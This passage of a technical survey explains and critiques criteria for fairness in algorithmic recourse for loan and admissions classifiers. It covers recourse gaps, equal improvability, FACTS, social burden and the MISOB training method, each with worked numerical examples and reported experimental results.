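All of these criteria need a causal model, and developers rarely know the true one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measured how estimating the model affects the results. On the data with non-linear links, the ordinary support vector machine had a causal gap of 0.12 under the true model. The gap was 0.30 under an estimated model that wrongly assumed linear links, and 0.27 under a more flexible one. In other cases, the estimated gap was too low, and the errors had no clear pattern. For the Adult data, nobody knows the true equations, so the researchers could not certify that any recommended action would work in practice.

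The methods can also give wrong advice when there are hidden causes, because they assume there are none. Suppose family wealth raises both salary and savings. The data might show savings rising by 30 cents for each extra dollar of pay, even if a raise itself adds only 10 cents. The applicant who followed the causal advice and got a $10,000 raise would then have a balance of $26,000 and a total of 215, and the lender would reject her again.

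A lender can reduce errors about the effect of a raise by collecting more data on people who get one, but nobody ever observes a person's twin in the other group. In the two-line model, $X$ is the opposite of the coin $U_X$ for group 0 and equal to it for group 1. Replacing the second equation with $X := U_X$ removes the group's effect. Half of each group has $X = 1$ in both models, and even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would produce the same data. Yet in the first model every rejected person would have been accepted in the other group, while in the second nobody's decision or cost would change.

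## Equal chances within an effort budget, and effects over time

Gupta and colleagues and von Kügelgen and colleagues measure the cost of recourse differently, but both average it over each group's rejected members. One person can dominate such an average. Suppose a lender rejects ten women and ten men. Nine of the women fall 1 unit short of the cut-off and the tenth falls 50 short, while every man falls 3 short. The women's average is 5.9 and the men's is 3, so the women are worse off by this measure, even though nine of the ten are closer to acceptance than any man.

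Lowering the women's cut-off by 1 would give nine of them loans, but the measured gap would rise from 2.9 to 46, because the only woman still without a loan is 49 away. An alternative is to fix an amount of effort and compare what members of each group can achieve with it.

### Bounded effort and burden

*On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi) proposed such a measure in March 2019, six months before Gupta and colleagues posted theirs. A person's reward is the improvement in the model's prediction, such as a higher predicted grade. The effort of changing a feature is the number of percentiles the person has to climb within their own group, and total effort is the average over all features. Suppose $50,000 is the 50th percentile of men's incomes and the 70th of women's, while $60,000 is the 60th percentile for men and the 90th for women. A raise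 from $50,000 to $60,000 then counts as an effort of 0.1 for a man and 0.2 for a woman. The idea comes from economic research on equality of opportunity, which attributes such differences between groups to circumstances.

Heidari and colleagues define three measures. In each, unfairness is the difference between the groups' averages.

| Measure | What each group's average contains |
|---|---|
| Bounded effort | The largest reward each person can gain with effort of at most $\delta$ |
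| Threshold reward | The least effort each person needs to gain a reward of at least $\delta$ |
| Effort-reward | The largest value of reward minus effort that each person can reach |

They calculated these for 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools, using three models that predicted final grades from 0 to 20. The ranking of the models depended on $\delta$. Under the threshold-reward measure, the same linear model was unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the reward chosen.

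The effort-reward measure does not require $\delta$, but it requires an exchange rate between reward and effort. Moving from the bottom to the top of one's group on every ranked feature adds 1 to the effort, which offsets a gain of one grade point on a 20-point scale. Heidari and colleagues give no evidence for that rate.

Heidari and colleagues also compared two linear models whose predictions were off by about 2 grade points on average. One used only features that students can change, and the other added features such as parents' education and jobs. The effort-reward unfairness between female and male students was 0.043 for the first model and 0.532 for the second, so models with similar accuracy can have very different effort gaps. The cause of the larger gap is less clear. Heidari and colleagues point out that the second model gave study time only a quarter of the weight that the first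 did, but this makes studying less worthwhile for both sexes. They also trained the second model with a much heavier penalty on large weights, so the extra features may not be responsible.

*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) introduced burden, the average distance from a group's members to the nearest profiles that would change their predictions. It searches for these profiles with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random profiles that receive a different prediction and repeatedly keeps, alters and mixes the closest ones. In the Adult census data, Black people and people recorded as "Other" had a higher burden than the remaining racial groups. The paper reports 99.2% accuracy for the underlying neural network, which is hard to believe when von Kügelgen and colleagues' classifier reached 78.4% on the same data. The finding may therefore not carry over to ordinary models.

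Kavouras and colleagues credit Ustun and colleagues with introducing fairness of recourse and Gupta and colleagues with formalising it. But Sharma and colleagues' burden, averaged over the people a model rejects, is the same quantity that Gupta and colleagues equalise. Heidari and colleagues' threshold-reward measure is also close to it, because the least effort needed to gain acceptance is the cost of recourse, although they measure effort in ranks. The new part of Gupta and colleagues' September 2019 paper was therefore the training. Sharma and colleagues only audited finished models, and Heidari and colleagues left a method for limiting effort-reward unfairness to future work.

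### Equal improvability

Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, sort features into three kinds. People can improve some of them, such as salary, in ways that affect their real qualification. They can manipulate others, such as marital status, without becoming better qualified, and they cannot change the rest, such as age. Only improvements count as effort. For a classifier that accepts anyone with a score $f(x)$ of at least 0.5, equal improvability requires

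$$P\Big(\max_{\mu(\Delta x_I)\le\delta} f(x+\Delta x)\ge 0.5 \,\Big|\, f(x)<0.5,\ z\Big) = P\Big(\max_{\mu(\Delta x_I)\le\delta} f(x+\Delta x)\ge 0.5 \,\Big|\, f(x)<0.5\Big)$$

for every group $z$. Here $\Delta x_I$ is the change to the improvable features, $\mu$ measures its size and $\delta$ is the effort budget. If $r(x)$ is the cost of recourse over the improvable features, the condition is that the share of rejected people with $r(x)\le\delta$ is the same in every group.

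In the example of the ten women and ten men, a budget of 2 would let 90% of the women and none of the men reach acceptance, so the men are now worse off. Moving the tenth woman from 50 to 500 would not change either percentage. Guldogan and colleagues give the rule of thumb that, among $n$ people, an outlier at distance $M$ can move the average by about $M/n$, but the share within the budget by at most $1/n$.

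The drawback is that the criterion ignores how far beyond the budget people are. If half of each group's rejected members are within the budget, the criterion holds even when the other half need a little more than the budget in one group and fifty times as much in the other. The woman's distance of 50 may be a recording error, but she may also be the person least likely ever to get a loan.

Bounded effort, as Guldogan and colleagues rewrite it for yes-or-no decisions, compares the share of each whole group that is both rejected and able to reach acceptance within the budget. Equal improvability considers only the rejected people in each group. Suppose a lender rejects 20 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men, and 10 people from each group could reach acceptance within the budget. Bounded effort holds because the share is 10% in both groups, but equal improvability fails because half of the rejected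 women could reach acceptance, compared with one in eight of the rejected men.

This also explains their theorem that any two of demographic parity, bounded effort and equal improvability imply the third. If $q_z$ is a group's rejection rate and $e_z$ is the share of its rejected members within reach, then demographic parity requires equal $q_z$, equal improvability requires equal $e_z$, and bounded effort requires equal $q_z e_z$. As long as none of these is zero, if two match across groups, so does the third, so a classifier with unequal acceptance rates can't satisfy both bounded effort and equal improvability. Equal improvability leaves out rejection rates, which Barrainkua and colleagues include through a measure called social burden.

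Guldogan and colleagues also prove that equal improvability implies equalised recourse when each group's single feature follows a bell curve with the same spread and each group has its own cut-off. Equal improvability then requires every cut-off to be equally far from its group's average, so the shortfalls of rejected members have the same distribution in every group. Rejection rates are also equal, so demographic parity and bounded effort hold too. The lemma therefore covers a case in which all these criteria agree, which they no longer do when the spreads differ.

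### Training for equal improvability

Guldogan and colleagues add a penalty $U_\delta$ to the average prediction loss, with $\lambda$ setting the balance:

$$\min_f \ \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(y_i,f(x_i)) + \lambda U_\delta.$$

Computing each version of the penalty requires the best score a rejected person could reach within the budget. For a linear model with effort measured as straight-line distance, that score is the person's current score plus $\delta$ times the length of the improvable features' weight vector. For other models, the program repeatedly moves the features in the direction that raises the score, and brings them back within the budget whenever the change exceeds it.

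The covariance version penalises association between group membership and the best score a person can reach. The density version uses a smooth curve to estimate the share of each group that could reach a score of 0.5. The loss version assumes the model should accept each rejected person after their best effort, and penalises differences between the groups' average errors at that point.

The loss version partly brings back the outlier problem. With logistic regression, the error for someone far below the cut-off grows in proportion to the shortfall, so the person 50 units away has an outsized effect on the group's average. The covariance version is less sensitive to distant people because the logistic curve flattens their scores.

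Guldogan and colleagues compared their methods with the training method from 2019 on synthetic data with 20,000 people in two groups. They measured disparity as the largest difference between the share of one group's rejected people who were within reach of acceptance and the same share among all rejected people.

| Training method | Error rate | Disparity in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 22.1% | 11.7 |
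| Equalised recourse | 23.5% | 3.6 |
| Bounded effort | 25.2% | 0.6 |
| Equal improvability, covariance | 25.3% | 0.3 |
| Equal improvability, density | 25.0% | 0.5 |
| Equal improvability, loss | 24.6% | 0.2 |

*Results for logistic regression, from Guldogan and colleagues.*

Equalising recourse removed about 70% of the disparity and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Methods designed to reduce this disparity eliminated nearly all of it and lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The comparison favours these methods because it measures disparity by the quantity they minimise.

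The real data had less disparity to begin with. For 195,665 Californians, with sex as the protected attribute and education as the improvable feature, the disparity fell from 3.1 points to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the error rate rose from 18.4% to between 19.3% and 20.0%. For 1,000 German borrowers split at age 30, the disparity fell from 4.1 points to between 1.5 and 3.5. The test sets had only 200 borrowers, and results for a single method varied by up to 2.6 points between runs, so the smallest of these improvements could be chance.

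In a separate experiment, Guldogan and colleagues tested the effect of outliers. They calculated the best linear boundary under each criterion for two groups, added 5% outliers to one group, far from the boundary, and calculated the boundaries again. They excluded the outliers when scoring the results.

| Boundary | Outliers present | Error rate | Disparity in share within reach | Gap in average cost |
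|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal improvability | No | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Equal improvability | Yes | 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Equalised recourse | No | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Equalised recourse | Yes | 2.0% | 0.348 | 0.291 |

*Effect of outliers on two criteria, from Guldogan and colleagues.*

The boundary for equalised recourse tilted to compensate for the outliers, which left the ordinary members of the two groups with very different prospects. This is good evidence against using the average as a target. It does not show that the training penalties are robust to outliers, because the boundaries came from formulas for the known distributions rather than from training.

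### Choosing the budget

Which group has the better chance of reaching acceptance can depend on the effort budget. Suppose four rejected women fall short by 1, 1, 5 and 5, and four rejected men all fall short by 3. Both groups average 3, so equalised recourse holds. With a budget of 2, half of the women and none of the men can reach acceptance. With a budget of 4, half of the women and all of the men can.

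Even when the same group is worse off at every budget, the size of the gap depends on the budget. In the credit-card example, where the two groups' incomes have standard deviations of 1 and 2, a budget of 0.1 puts approval within reach of 8% of rejected people in the first group and 4% in the second. The shares are 68% and 38% with a budget of 1, and 99.7% and 87% with a budget of 3. The gap peaks at about 32 percentage points when the budget is about 1.4. A lender who wanted to look fair could therefore pick a very small or a very large budget.

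Guldogan and colleagues set the budget separately for each data set. The German borrowers could change features such as occupation by one level, so an unskilled worker could become skilled but not highly qualified, while the Californians could change their education by up to three levels. These are reasonable guesses about what people can do, but they have to be justified for each data set.

### Comparing whole curves

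FACTS, a framework by Kavouras and colleagues, plots the share of each group that can reach acceptance against the cost allowed, rather than relying on a single budget. Equal improvability compares two groups' curves at one cost, and most of the FACTS criteria compare them in other ways.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | The share for whom some action works, whatever it costs |
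| Equal choice for recourse | The number of actions that each work for at least a share $\phi$ of the group |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | The share who can reach acceptance at a cost of at most $c$ |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | The lowest cost at which a share $\phi$ can reach acceptance |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | The whole curve |
| Equal conditional mean recourse | The average cost among those who can reach acceptance |

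In their example of the group with one outlier, the two groups' average costs are 2 and 2.2. Within a budget of 2, however, 80% of the group with the higher average can reach acceptance, compared with 60% of the other, so the group that is worse off by average cost is better off by this measure.

The test for the whole curve uses the largest vertical distance between the two groups' curves. Kavouras and colleagues take the threshold for this distance from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples could come from the same distribution. With 100 rejected people in each group and a 5% significance level, the threshold is about 19 percentage points, so an audit of small groups can detect only large differences.

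Most of the criteria have two forms. In the first, each person takes whichever action costs them least. In the second, an institution applies one action to everybody, such as a training programme. The second form suits a government or employer deciding which programme to fund. It also reduces the problem of setting costs, because FACTS assigns an action the same cost for every member of a subgroup. A wrong figure therefore affects women and men alike.

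Kavouras and colleagues audited a logistic regression trained on the Adult data. Among rejected people who were married, worked full time and had clerical jobs, working overtime in a managerial job would have reversed the decision for 72% of the men. No single action would have done so for at least 70% of the women, so the unfairness score under equal cost of effectiveness was infinite.

That result is partly due to the search, because FACTS changes only features that define the subgroup and so did not try a different type of employer here. It did try this for a narrower subgroup, limited to white people in private companies. Two actions, both including a switch to self-employment, each worked for about 75% of the women in that subgroup.

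In the narrower subgroup, the shares of women and men who could reach acceptance differed by 0.04 percentage points, but men had six more actions than women that worked for at least 70% of their group. The subgroup ranked first for unfairness under equal choice and 10,063rd under equal effectiveness. An auditor who searches thousands of subgroups will find large gaps by chance, and the 19-point threshold applies to a single comparison.

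### People act and the model retrains

All of these criteria describe one moment. Heidari and colleagues also simulated what happens after people respond. In the simulation, each Portuguese student copied the student in the data whose profile offered the largest reward minus effort, if that difference was positive. They then measured how separate female and male students were in their features, using indices that sociologists developed for residential segregation.

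When Heidari and colleagues trained a linear model with a mild fairness constraint, female students ended up less clustered together than before. With a strong constraint, the students ended up more clustered than at the start. The researchers suggest that a better prediction works in opposite directions, because a member of the disadvantaged group who gets one has less reason to change but also becomes a role model for others.

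Guldogan and colleagues ran a longer simulation in which the classifier adapts too. Two groups have bell-curve distributions of one feature, and the top 20% of the population count as qualified. In each round, the lender sets the cut-off for each group that best meets a given criterion while keeping the error rate at or below 10%. Rejected people then improve, and those closer to the cut-off improve more. The measure of success is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

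From three of the four starting points tested, demographic parity, bounded effort, equalised recourse and equal improvability all brought the groups closer together than a classifier trained only for accuracy did, and equal improvability did so fastest. The exception was the starting point where the two groups had the same average but one had twice the spread of the other, which is the pattern in the credit-card example.

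The assumed response to rejection is extreme, given that the groups' standard deviations are between 0.5 and 2. A person who falls short by $d$ improves by $1/(d+0.25)^2$, which is about 0.1 units for someone 3 units short, 0.64 for someone 1 unit short, and almost 16 for someone who barely falls short.

With a more cautious rule, nobody more than 0.8 short of the threshold improved. Starting from groups with averages of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 3 and 1, equalised recourse, bounded effort and equal opportunity all widened the gap between the groups, while equal improvability narrowed it. This is a good reason to be wary of equalised recourse, but the rule favours equal improvability, which also assumes that only people close to the threshold can improve.

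One of their worked examples shows how equalised recourse can go wrong in a single round. The dollar amounts here are illustrative. In each of two groups, a third of applicants have incomes up to $5,000 above the correct cut-off and a third have incomes up to $5,000 below it. The last third are $5,000 to $10,000 below it in group A, and $95,000 to $100,000 below it in group B. Rejected people can raise their income by $5,000, and do so if that would get them accepted.

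If the lender uses the correct cut-off for both groups, it makes no mistakes, and half of the rejected people in each group can reach acceptance, so equal improvability holds. After one round, two-thirds of each group are above the cut-off, and the total variation distance is 1/3. But the average shortfall is $5,000 in group A and $50,000 in group B. To equalise these averages with the fewest errors, the lender must lower group B's cut-off by $92,500. It then accepts group B's middle third, who no longer have a reason to improve, and the total variation distance after one round is 2/3.

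Total variation distance depends only on people's features, not on the decisions they receive. Under equalised recourse, the middle third of group B get loans immediately. The loans are good for them only if they can repay, and in this example they can't.

### Recourse that separates groups

Groups with equal recourse costs can also be advised to make different changes. Gao and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation*, describe a lender that advises men to raise their credit scores and women to get more education. Both groups may find their advice equally easy to follow. If everyone follows it, men will end up with unusually high credit scores and women with unusually high levels of education. A recession that makes credit scores hard to raise would then hurt men much more.

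They tested this with an invented population of men and women, some of whom repay loans and some of whom default. Their segregation index adds up distances between men and women and subtracts a distance between men. The index started at 2.90 and rose to 3.23 after all the defaulters followed advice to make the smallest change that crossed the boundary. With advice limited to realistic profiles, it rose to 3.42. They also proved that both kinds of advice always raise the index for populations of this shape.

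The index increased even though men and women did not move apart. The boundary in the example is horizontal, so the shortest route to acceptance is straight up, and nobody's left-right position changes. Defaulters of both sexes move closer to the people who repay, so the existing sideways difference between the sexes becomes a larger part of the remaining distance. Because the index measures separation relative to other distances, the example is weaker evidence of segregation than it seems from the numbers. The advice about credit scores and education is a better illustration because the two groups move in different directions.

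Gao and Lakkaraju propose balanced recourse, which recommends profiles that are common among accepted members of both groups. In the invented population, this method lowered the index to 2.35. They report that in data on lending, school admissions and law enforcement, existing methods often increased segregation, while theirs reduced it without significantly raising the cost of recourse. Their results all assume that everyone can and does follow the advice, which they describe as the worst case for segregation.

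### Advice that expires

Simulations with retraining raise a further problem, because a lender may change its model while people are still acting on advice from the old one. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, by Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, was an early study of how such updates affect advice already given. More recent work looks at cases where the advice itself causes the model to change.

Suppose a lender accepts applicants at any level of savings where at least 60% of past borrowers repaid. At $5,000, 80 out of 100 did. The lender advises rejected applicants to reach $5,000, and 100 of them do so by borrowing from relatives. Only 20 of these repay the lender. When the lender retrains its model on all 200 cases, the repayment rate at $5,000 is 50%, so the model now rejects people at that level, including anyone still saving towards it. If the 100 had also repaid at a rate of 80%, the model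 would still accept people with $5,000.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) turns this into a requirement. A recourse method is performatively valid for a set of people if the retrained model still accepts everyone in the set whose advice worked under the original model, whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed advice. A lender could check this for women and men separately. A method might pass for one group and fail for the other, even if following the advice took the same effort from both groups.

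Advice can also become outdated when applicants compete for limited places, because other people's improvements can raise the cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* presents a system trained to account for this and recommend changes that should remain sufficient for a chosen period, so applicants can wait within that period before reapplying.

When competition is pushing the cut-off up, the recommended target has to be above today's cut-off, so a longer guarantee generally requires more effort from applicants. A shorter guarantee gives less protection to a group whose members need longer to follow the advice.

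## Counting how many are rejected, and who is rejected wrongly

The recourse gap and equal improvability compare only rejected people, so a lender can satisfy either criterion while rejecting most of one group and hardly anyone from another. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that fairness in recourse also depends on who is more likely to need it. They also object that the usual averages do not distinguish qualified people rejected by mistake from people rejected correctly.

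### Averaging over the whole group

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a loan, and 50 of each would repay it. The lender rejects 60 of the women and 30 of the men, and in each group the rejected applicants are on average 2 units from acceptance. The recourse gap is zero, although twice as many women as men have to change something to get a loan.

Expected cost, the first of Barrainkua and colleagues' measures, averages over everyone in a group and counts accepted people as zero. If $\mathrm{AR}_s$ is the acceptance rate of group $s$, then

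$$C_s = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x) \mid h(x)=-1,\ s\big]\,(1-\mathrm{AR}_s),$$

which is the average cost among the rejected times the rejection rate. In the example it is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for women and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for men.

Barrainkua and colleagues calculated both averages for FairSVM on von Kügelgen and colleagues' synthetic data, using the version with linear links between features. The two groups had similar average costs among rejected people, but one group had a much higher average cost over all its members, because FairSVM rejected a much larger share of them. A causal variant of FairSVM showed the same pattern.

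These data suit the critique because an accurate classifier rejects one group more often than the other. In the data with non-linear outcomes, an accurate classifier rejects both groups at the same rate, so the two averages would lead to the same conclusion.

Expected cost also has a drawback, because it counts correct rejections. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another would repay, and the lender makes no mistakes. It rejects 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. If rejected people in both groups are a distance of 2 from acceptance, the expected costs are 0.4 and 1.2. To equalise them without making any mistakes, the lender would need a boundary that leaves the second group's rejected members a third as far away as the first group's, which may not exist.

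### The burden on qualified people

The second measure, social burden, counts only people who deserve acceptance. It comes from Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, who were studying a different problem. Some borrowers raise their credit scores without becoming more likely to repay, for example by opening extra credit lines. A lender that expects this sets a higher cut-off, which also shuts out honest borrowers who would repay. Social burden is the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to gain acceptance, whether or not they actually try. Since qualified people who are already accepted pay nothing, it can be written as

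$$B_s = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x) \mid y=+1,\ h(x)=-1,\ s\big]\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_s),$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_s$ is the group's true positive rate.

In the loan example, suppose the lender accepts 30 of the 50 women and 45 of the 50 men who would repay. The true positive rates are 0.6 for women and 0.9 for men. If the wrongly rejected applicants in each group are also at an average distance of 2 from acceptance, the social burdens are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for women and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for men.

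| Measure | Whose costs it adds up | What it divides by | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the recourse gap | All rejected members | Number of rejected members | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected cost | All rejected members | Number of members | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Social burden | Rejected members who are qualified | Number of qualified members | 0.8 | 0.2 |

*Three ways of averaging the same rejections.*

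Milli and colleagues left out unqualified people because a loan can harm a borrower who defaults, so making loans easier for such people to get does not clearly benefit them. They report that most of their results also hold for a version that covers everyone, which is the expected cost that Barrainkua and colleagues later used.

Their main result about groups is that raising the cut-off widens the difference in social burden if one group's qualified members tend to have lower scores. Suppose the qualified members of group A score 50, 60, 70 and 80, those of group B score 40, 50, 60 and 70, and each missing point costs 1. With a cut-off of 55, the burden is 1.25 for A and 5 for B, a difference of 3.75. With a cut-off of 65, it is 5 for A and 11.25 for B, a difference of 6.25. If we average the cost only over the qualified people who fall short, the difference is 5 at both cut-offs, so that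 average doesn't reflect the increase.

Qualified members of a group can score lower for reasons unrelated to their ability. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful non-native speakers. Groups with identical scores can also face different burdens. If every change costs group B 1.5 times what it costs group A, group B's burden is 1.5 times as large, and the difference grows whenever the cut-off rises.

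They checked the first result on 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under the simple assumption that each extra point costs the same, the gap in burden between the two groups grew as the cut-off rose.

Social burden can reverse a comparison between groups. In the credit-card example, a cut-off at the shared average produces a recourse gap of 0.80, but both groups have a social burden of zero because the lender wrongly rejects nobody. If the lender raises the cut-off to 1, the second group is worse off by the 2019 measure, because its incomes vary more and its rejected members are farther from the cut-off on average (2.02 against 1.29). But the first group has the higher social burden (0.37 against 0.20), because the lender accepts only 32% of its qualified members, compared with 62% of the second group's.

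Neither answer is wrong, because the measures address different complaints. Social burden covers the complaint of someone who should have been accepted. It leaves out the rejected applicant who is a poor risk today and wants to know how to become a better one, although Gupta and colleagues' argument about agency applies to that person too.

Social burden is also harder to measure, because it requires knowing which rejected people were qualified. A lender sees whether people repay only after lending to them, so it usually has no record of which rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers avoid this problem by using data sets that record an outcome for everyone.

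### Equal true positive rates are not enough

Equal opportunity equalises the true positive rate, which is part of the formula for social burden, but it does not guarantee equal burdens, because the average cost among the wrongly rejected can still differ. Suppose the lender starts accepting 45 of the 50 women who would repay, the same as for men. The five women it still rejects are likely to be those who were farthest from acceptance. If they are 6 away on average, the women's burden is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, three times the men's 0.2. Groups with different true positive rates can also have equal burdens. This happens with rates of 0.6 and 0.9 if the wrongly rejected are on average 1 away in the first group and 4 away in the second.

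Barrainkua and colleagues were not the first to apply this idea to recourse. Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*, proposed a measure called normalised accuracy weighted burden. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, give its formula:

$$\mathrm{NAWB}_s = \frac{\sum_{i} d(x_i, x_i')}{L \cdot N_s^{+}},$$

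where the sum runs over the group's wrongly rejected members, $x_i'$ is the nearby accepted profile found for person $i$, $N_s^{+}$ is the number of qualified members and $L$ is the number of features. Apart from $L$, which is the same for every group, this is social burden.

The 2022 work seems to have a clear enough connection to existing criteria for fair predictions, though Barrainkua and colleagues, who describe it as close to theirs, say it lacks one. Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues, in *CounterFair*, describe the measure without $L$ as the false negative rate times the average distance, and the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.

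CounterFair also reports results for a classifier trained on the German credit data, which wrongly rejected 28 men and 8 women in the test set. Its errors favoured women overall, but when each of these people received the lowest-cost advice available, the women had the higher burden.

### Closing a gap by making people worse off

Any criterion based on a gap can be met by harming the better-off group, a problem that philosophers call levelling down. The lender in the example can remove the difference between burdens of 0.8 and 0.2 by rejecting another 15 men who would repay. This lowers the men's true positive rate to 0.6 and makes no woman better off. If the lender instead improved its model until the burdens were 0.5 and 0.1, both groups would gain, but a gap of 0.4 would remain. The 2019 criterion has the same weakness.

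Equalising the advice without changing the classifier requires levelling down. CounterFair can choose profiles for the wrongly rejected so that the groups' burdens are equal. But nobody's advice can have a lower cost than their nearest feasible profile, so the program can close the gap only by giving higher-cost advice to the group that was better off, which in the German data was the men. Kuratomi and colleagues recommend looking at the lowest-cost advice first, because equalised advice might hide a bias in the model.

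Barrainkua and colleagues argue that levelling down is unacceptable for essential goods and services, and that the aim should be to reduce every group's burden. They propose reporting the burden of the worst-off group, $\max_s B_s$, alongside the gap. This idea is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off people fare under them. By this measure, burdens of 0.5 and 0.1 are better than 0.8 and 0.8.

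The worst-group figure should also be reported with other figures. It ranks burdens of 0.50 and 0.49 ahead of 0.51 and 0.05, although the second pair is far better for one group and almost the same for the other. A lender could reduce every group's burden to zero by accepting everyone, so the measure is useful only with a check on accuracy.

### Training with MISOB

Barrainkua and colleagues' training method is called MISOB, for "minimax social burden". A developer first trains a classifier in the ordinary way. In each later round, the program finds recourse for every qualified person whom the current classifier rejects and records its cost as that person's burden $b_i$. Everyone else has a burden of zero. The program then retrains the classifier with the weight

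$$\phi_i = 1 + \alpha N\, \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

on each person's error, where $N$ is the number of people in the data (or in the batch the program is processing) and $\alpha$ is a number the developer chooses. If nobody has a burden, all the weights are 1.

Suppose there are 20 people in the data, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the classifier rejects three people who would repay, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2. The extra weight is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the formula divides it in proportion to distance, so the three weights are 1.86, 2.71 and 4.43. The 2019 reweighting would instead give the farthest person the lowest weight, 0.25.

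MISOB can also change the decisions of a flexible model, which the 2019 weights can't. In the earlier case of ten applicants with the same profile, eight of whom defaulted, giving the two who repaid a weight of 4.43 each brings their total to 8.86, against 8 for the defaulters. A model that can decide each profile separately then accepts all ten. In general, a weight of $w$ on the people who repay lowers the repayment rate at which such a model accepts a profile from 50% to $1/(1+w)$, which is about 18% here. MISOB therefore works by lowering this threshold, most of all for profiles whose qualified members are far from acceptance, and some of the people accepted as a result will default.

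The same example shows why the rounds might not converge. Once the model accepts the profile, nobody who has it carries a burden, so their weights return to 1, which pushes the model back towards rejecting all ten. Barrainkua and colleagues do not prove convergence and leave the question to future research. They trained for three passes through the data without the weights and three more with them. Each pass changes a neural network only gradually, which probably dampens these swings. Barrainkua and colleagues also found that longer training brought no substantial gains.

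The extra weight also always adds up to $\alpha N$, however small the burden. If the classifier wrongly rejects a single person out of 1,000, that person's weight is 301, even if they fall only slightly short. One person with a very high cost, perhaps because of a recording error, can receive most of the extra weight, leaving little for everyone else.

The formula doesn't use group labels, so developers can train one classifier and audit it afterwards for any groups they like, including combinations such as older women, provided they have group labels for the people in the audit. Barrainkua and colleagues see this as an advantage over earlier methods and list the 2019 work among those that need group labels in training. FairSVM does need them, but the 2019 weights don't.

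Because MISOB leaves out the labels, it does not directly minimise the worst-off group's burden, despite its name. Suppose 1,000 qualified men have an average burden of 0.2 and 50 qualified women have an average of 0.8. The men's total burden is 200 and the women's is 40, so five-sixths of the extra weight goes to the better-off group. The average woman gets four times as much extra weight as the average man, which helps, but a small group still has limited influence on where a shared boundary goes. Experiments are needed to check whether the worst-off group gains.

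### The Adult experiments

The main test used the Adult census data, where a person is accepted if the model predicts that they earn more than $50,000 a year. Barrainkua and colleagues trained a simple neural network and compared groups by race, sex and the two combined. They set $\alpha$ to 0.3 and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

They measured cost as the straight-line distance from a person's profile to one suggested by one of three recourse methods. Growing Spheres samples points in larger and larger spheres around a person until it finds one that the classifier accepts. The method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell moves a person's profile step by step towards acceptance while keeping it close to the original. C-CHVAE searches for a realistic profile using a second neural network that has learned what real profiles look like.

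For comparison, they used a post-processing method that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed along with equal opportunity. It keeps the trained classifier unchanged and randomly flips some of its decisions, with probabilities that depend on the group, so that the true positive rates match across groups.

| Groups | Recourse method | Worst-group burden: ordinary network | Post-processing | MISOB | Gap: ordinary network | Gap: MISOB |
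|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Growing Spheres | 4.56 | 4.96 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Race | Wachter | 1.28 | 1.55 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Race | C-CHVAE | 6.25 | 11.20 | 4.03 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Sex | Growing Spheres | 4.73 | 24.46 | 2.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sex | Wachter | 1.29 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Sex | C-CHVAE | 6.43 | 12.97 | 4.18 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Race and sex | Growing Spheres | 5.13 | 5.12 | 3.37 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
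| Race and sex | Wachter | 1.40 | 1.94 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Race and sex | C-CHVAE | 7.37 | 18.25 | 5.36 | 3.53 | 2.11 |

*Social burden on the Adult data, from Barrainkua and colleagues. The gap is the largest difference in burden between two groups.*

MISOB lowered the worst-off group's burden by 27% to 45% and the worst-off group's expected cost by 11% to 20%. Accuracy stayed at 81% or rose to 82%. The lowest true positive rate of any racial group rose from 27% to between 48% and 59%, depending on the recourse method.

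The gap in burden between groups grew in six of the nine cases. With Growing Spheres and groups by race, it rose from almost nothing to 0.85, although the worst-off group's burden fell by a third. An auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the ordinary network, under which every racial group had a burden of about 4.5, to the MISOB network, under which none had more than about 3. In seven of the nine cases, the worst-off group had a lower burden under MISOB than the best-off group had under the ordinary network, so every group's burden must have fallen. The averages don't show whether this also happened in the other two cases, which both involve race and sex combined.

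The gap between the groups' acceptance rates also widened in all nine cases. With Growing Spheres, the rate for the sex with fewer acceptances rose from 6% to 10%, while the other's rose from 13% to 26%. Barrainkua and colleagues' argument against gap measures supports this outcome because both sexes did better. The argument is weaker when places are limited, because a large rise for one group can then leave fewer places for the other.

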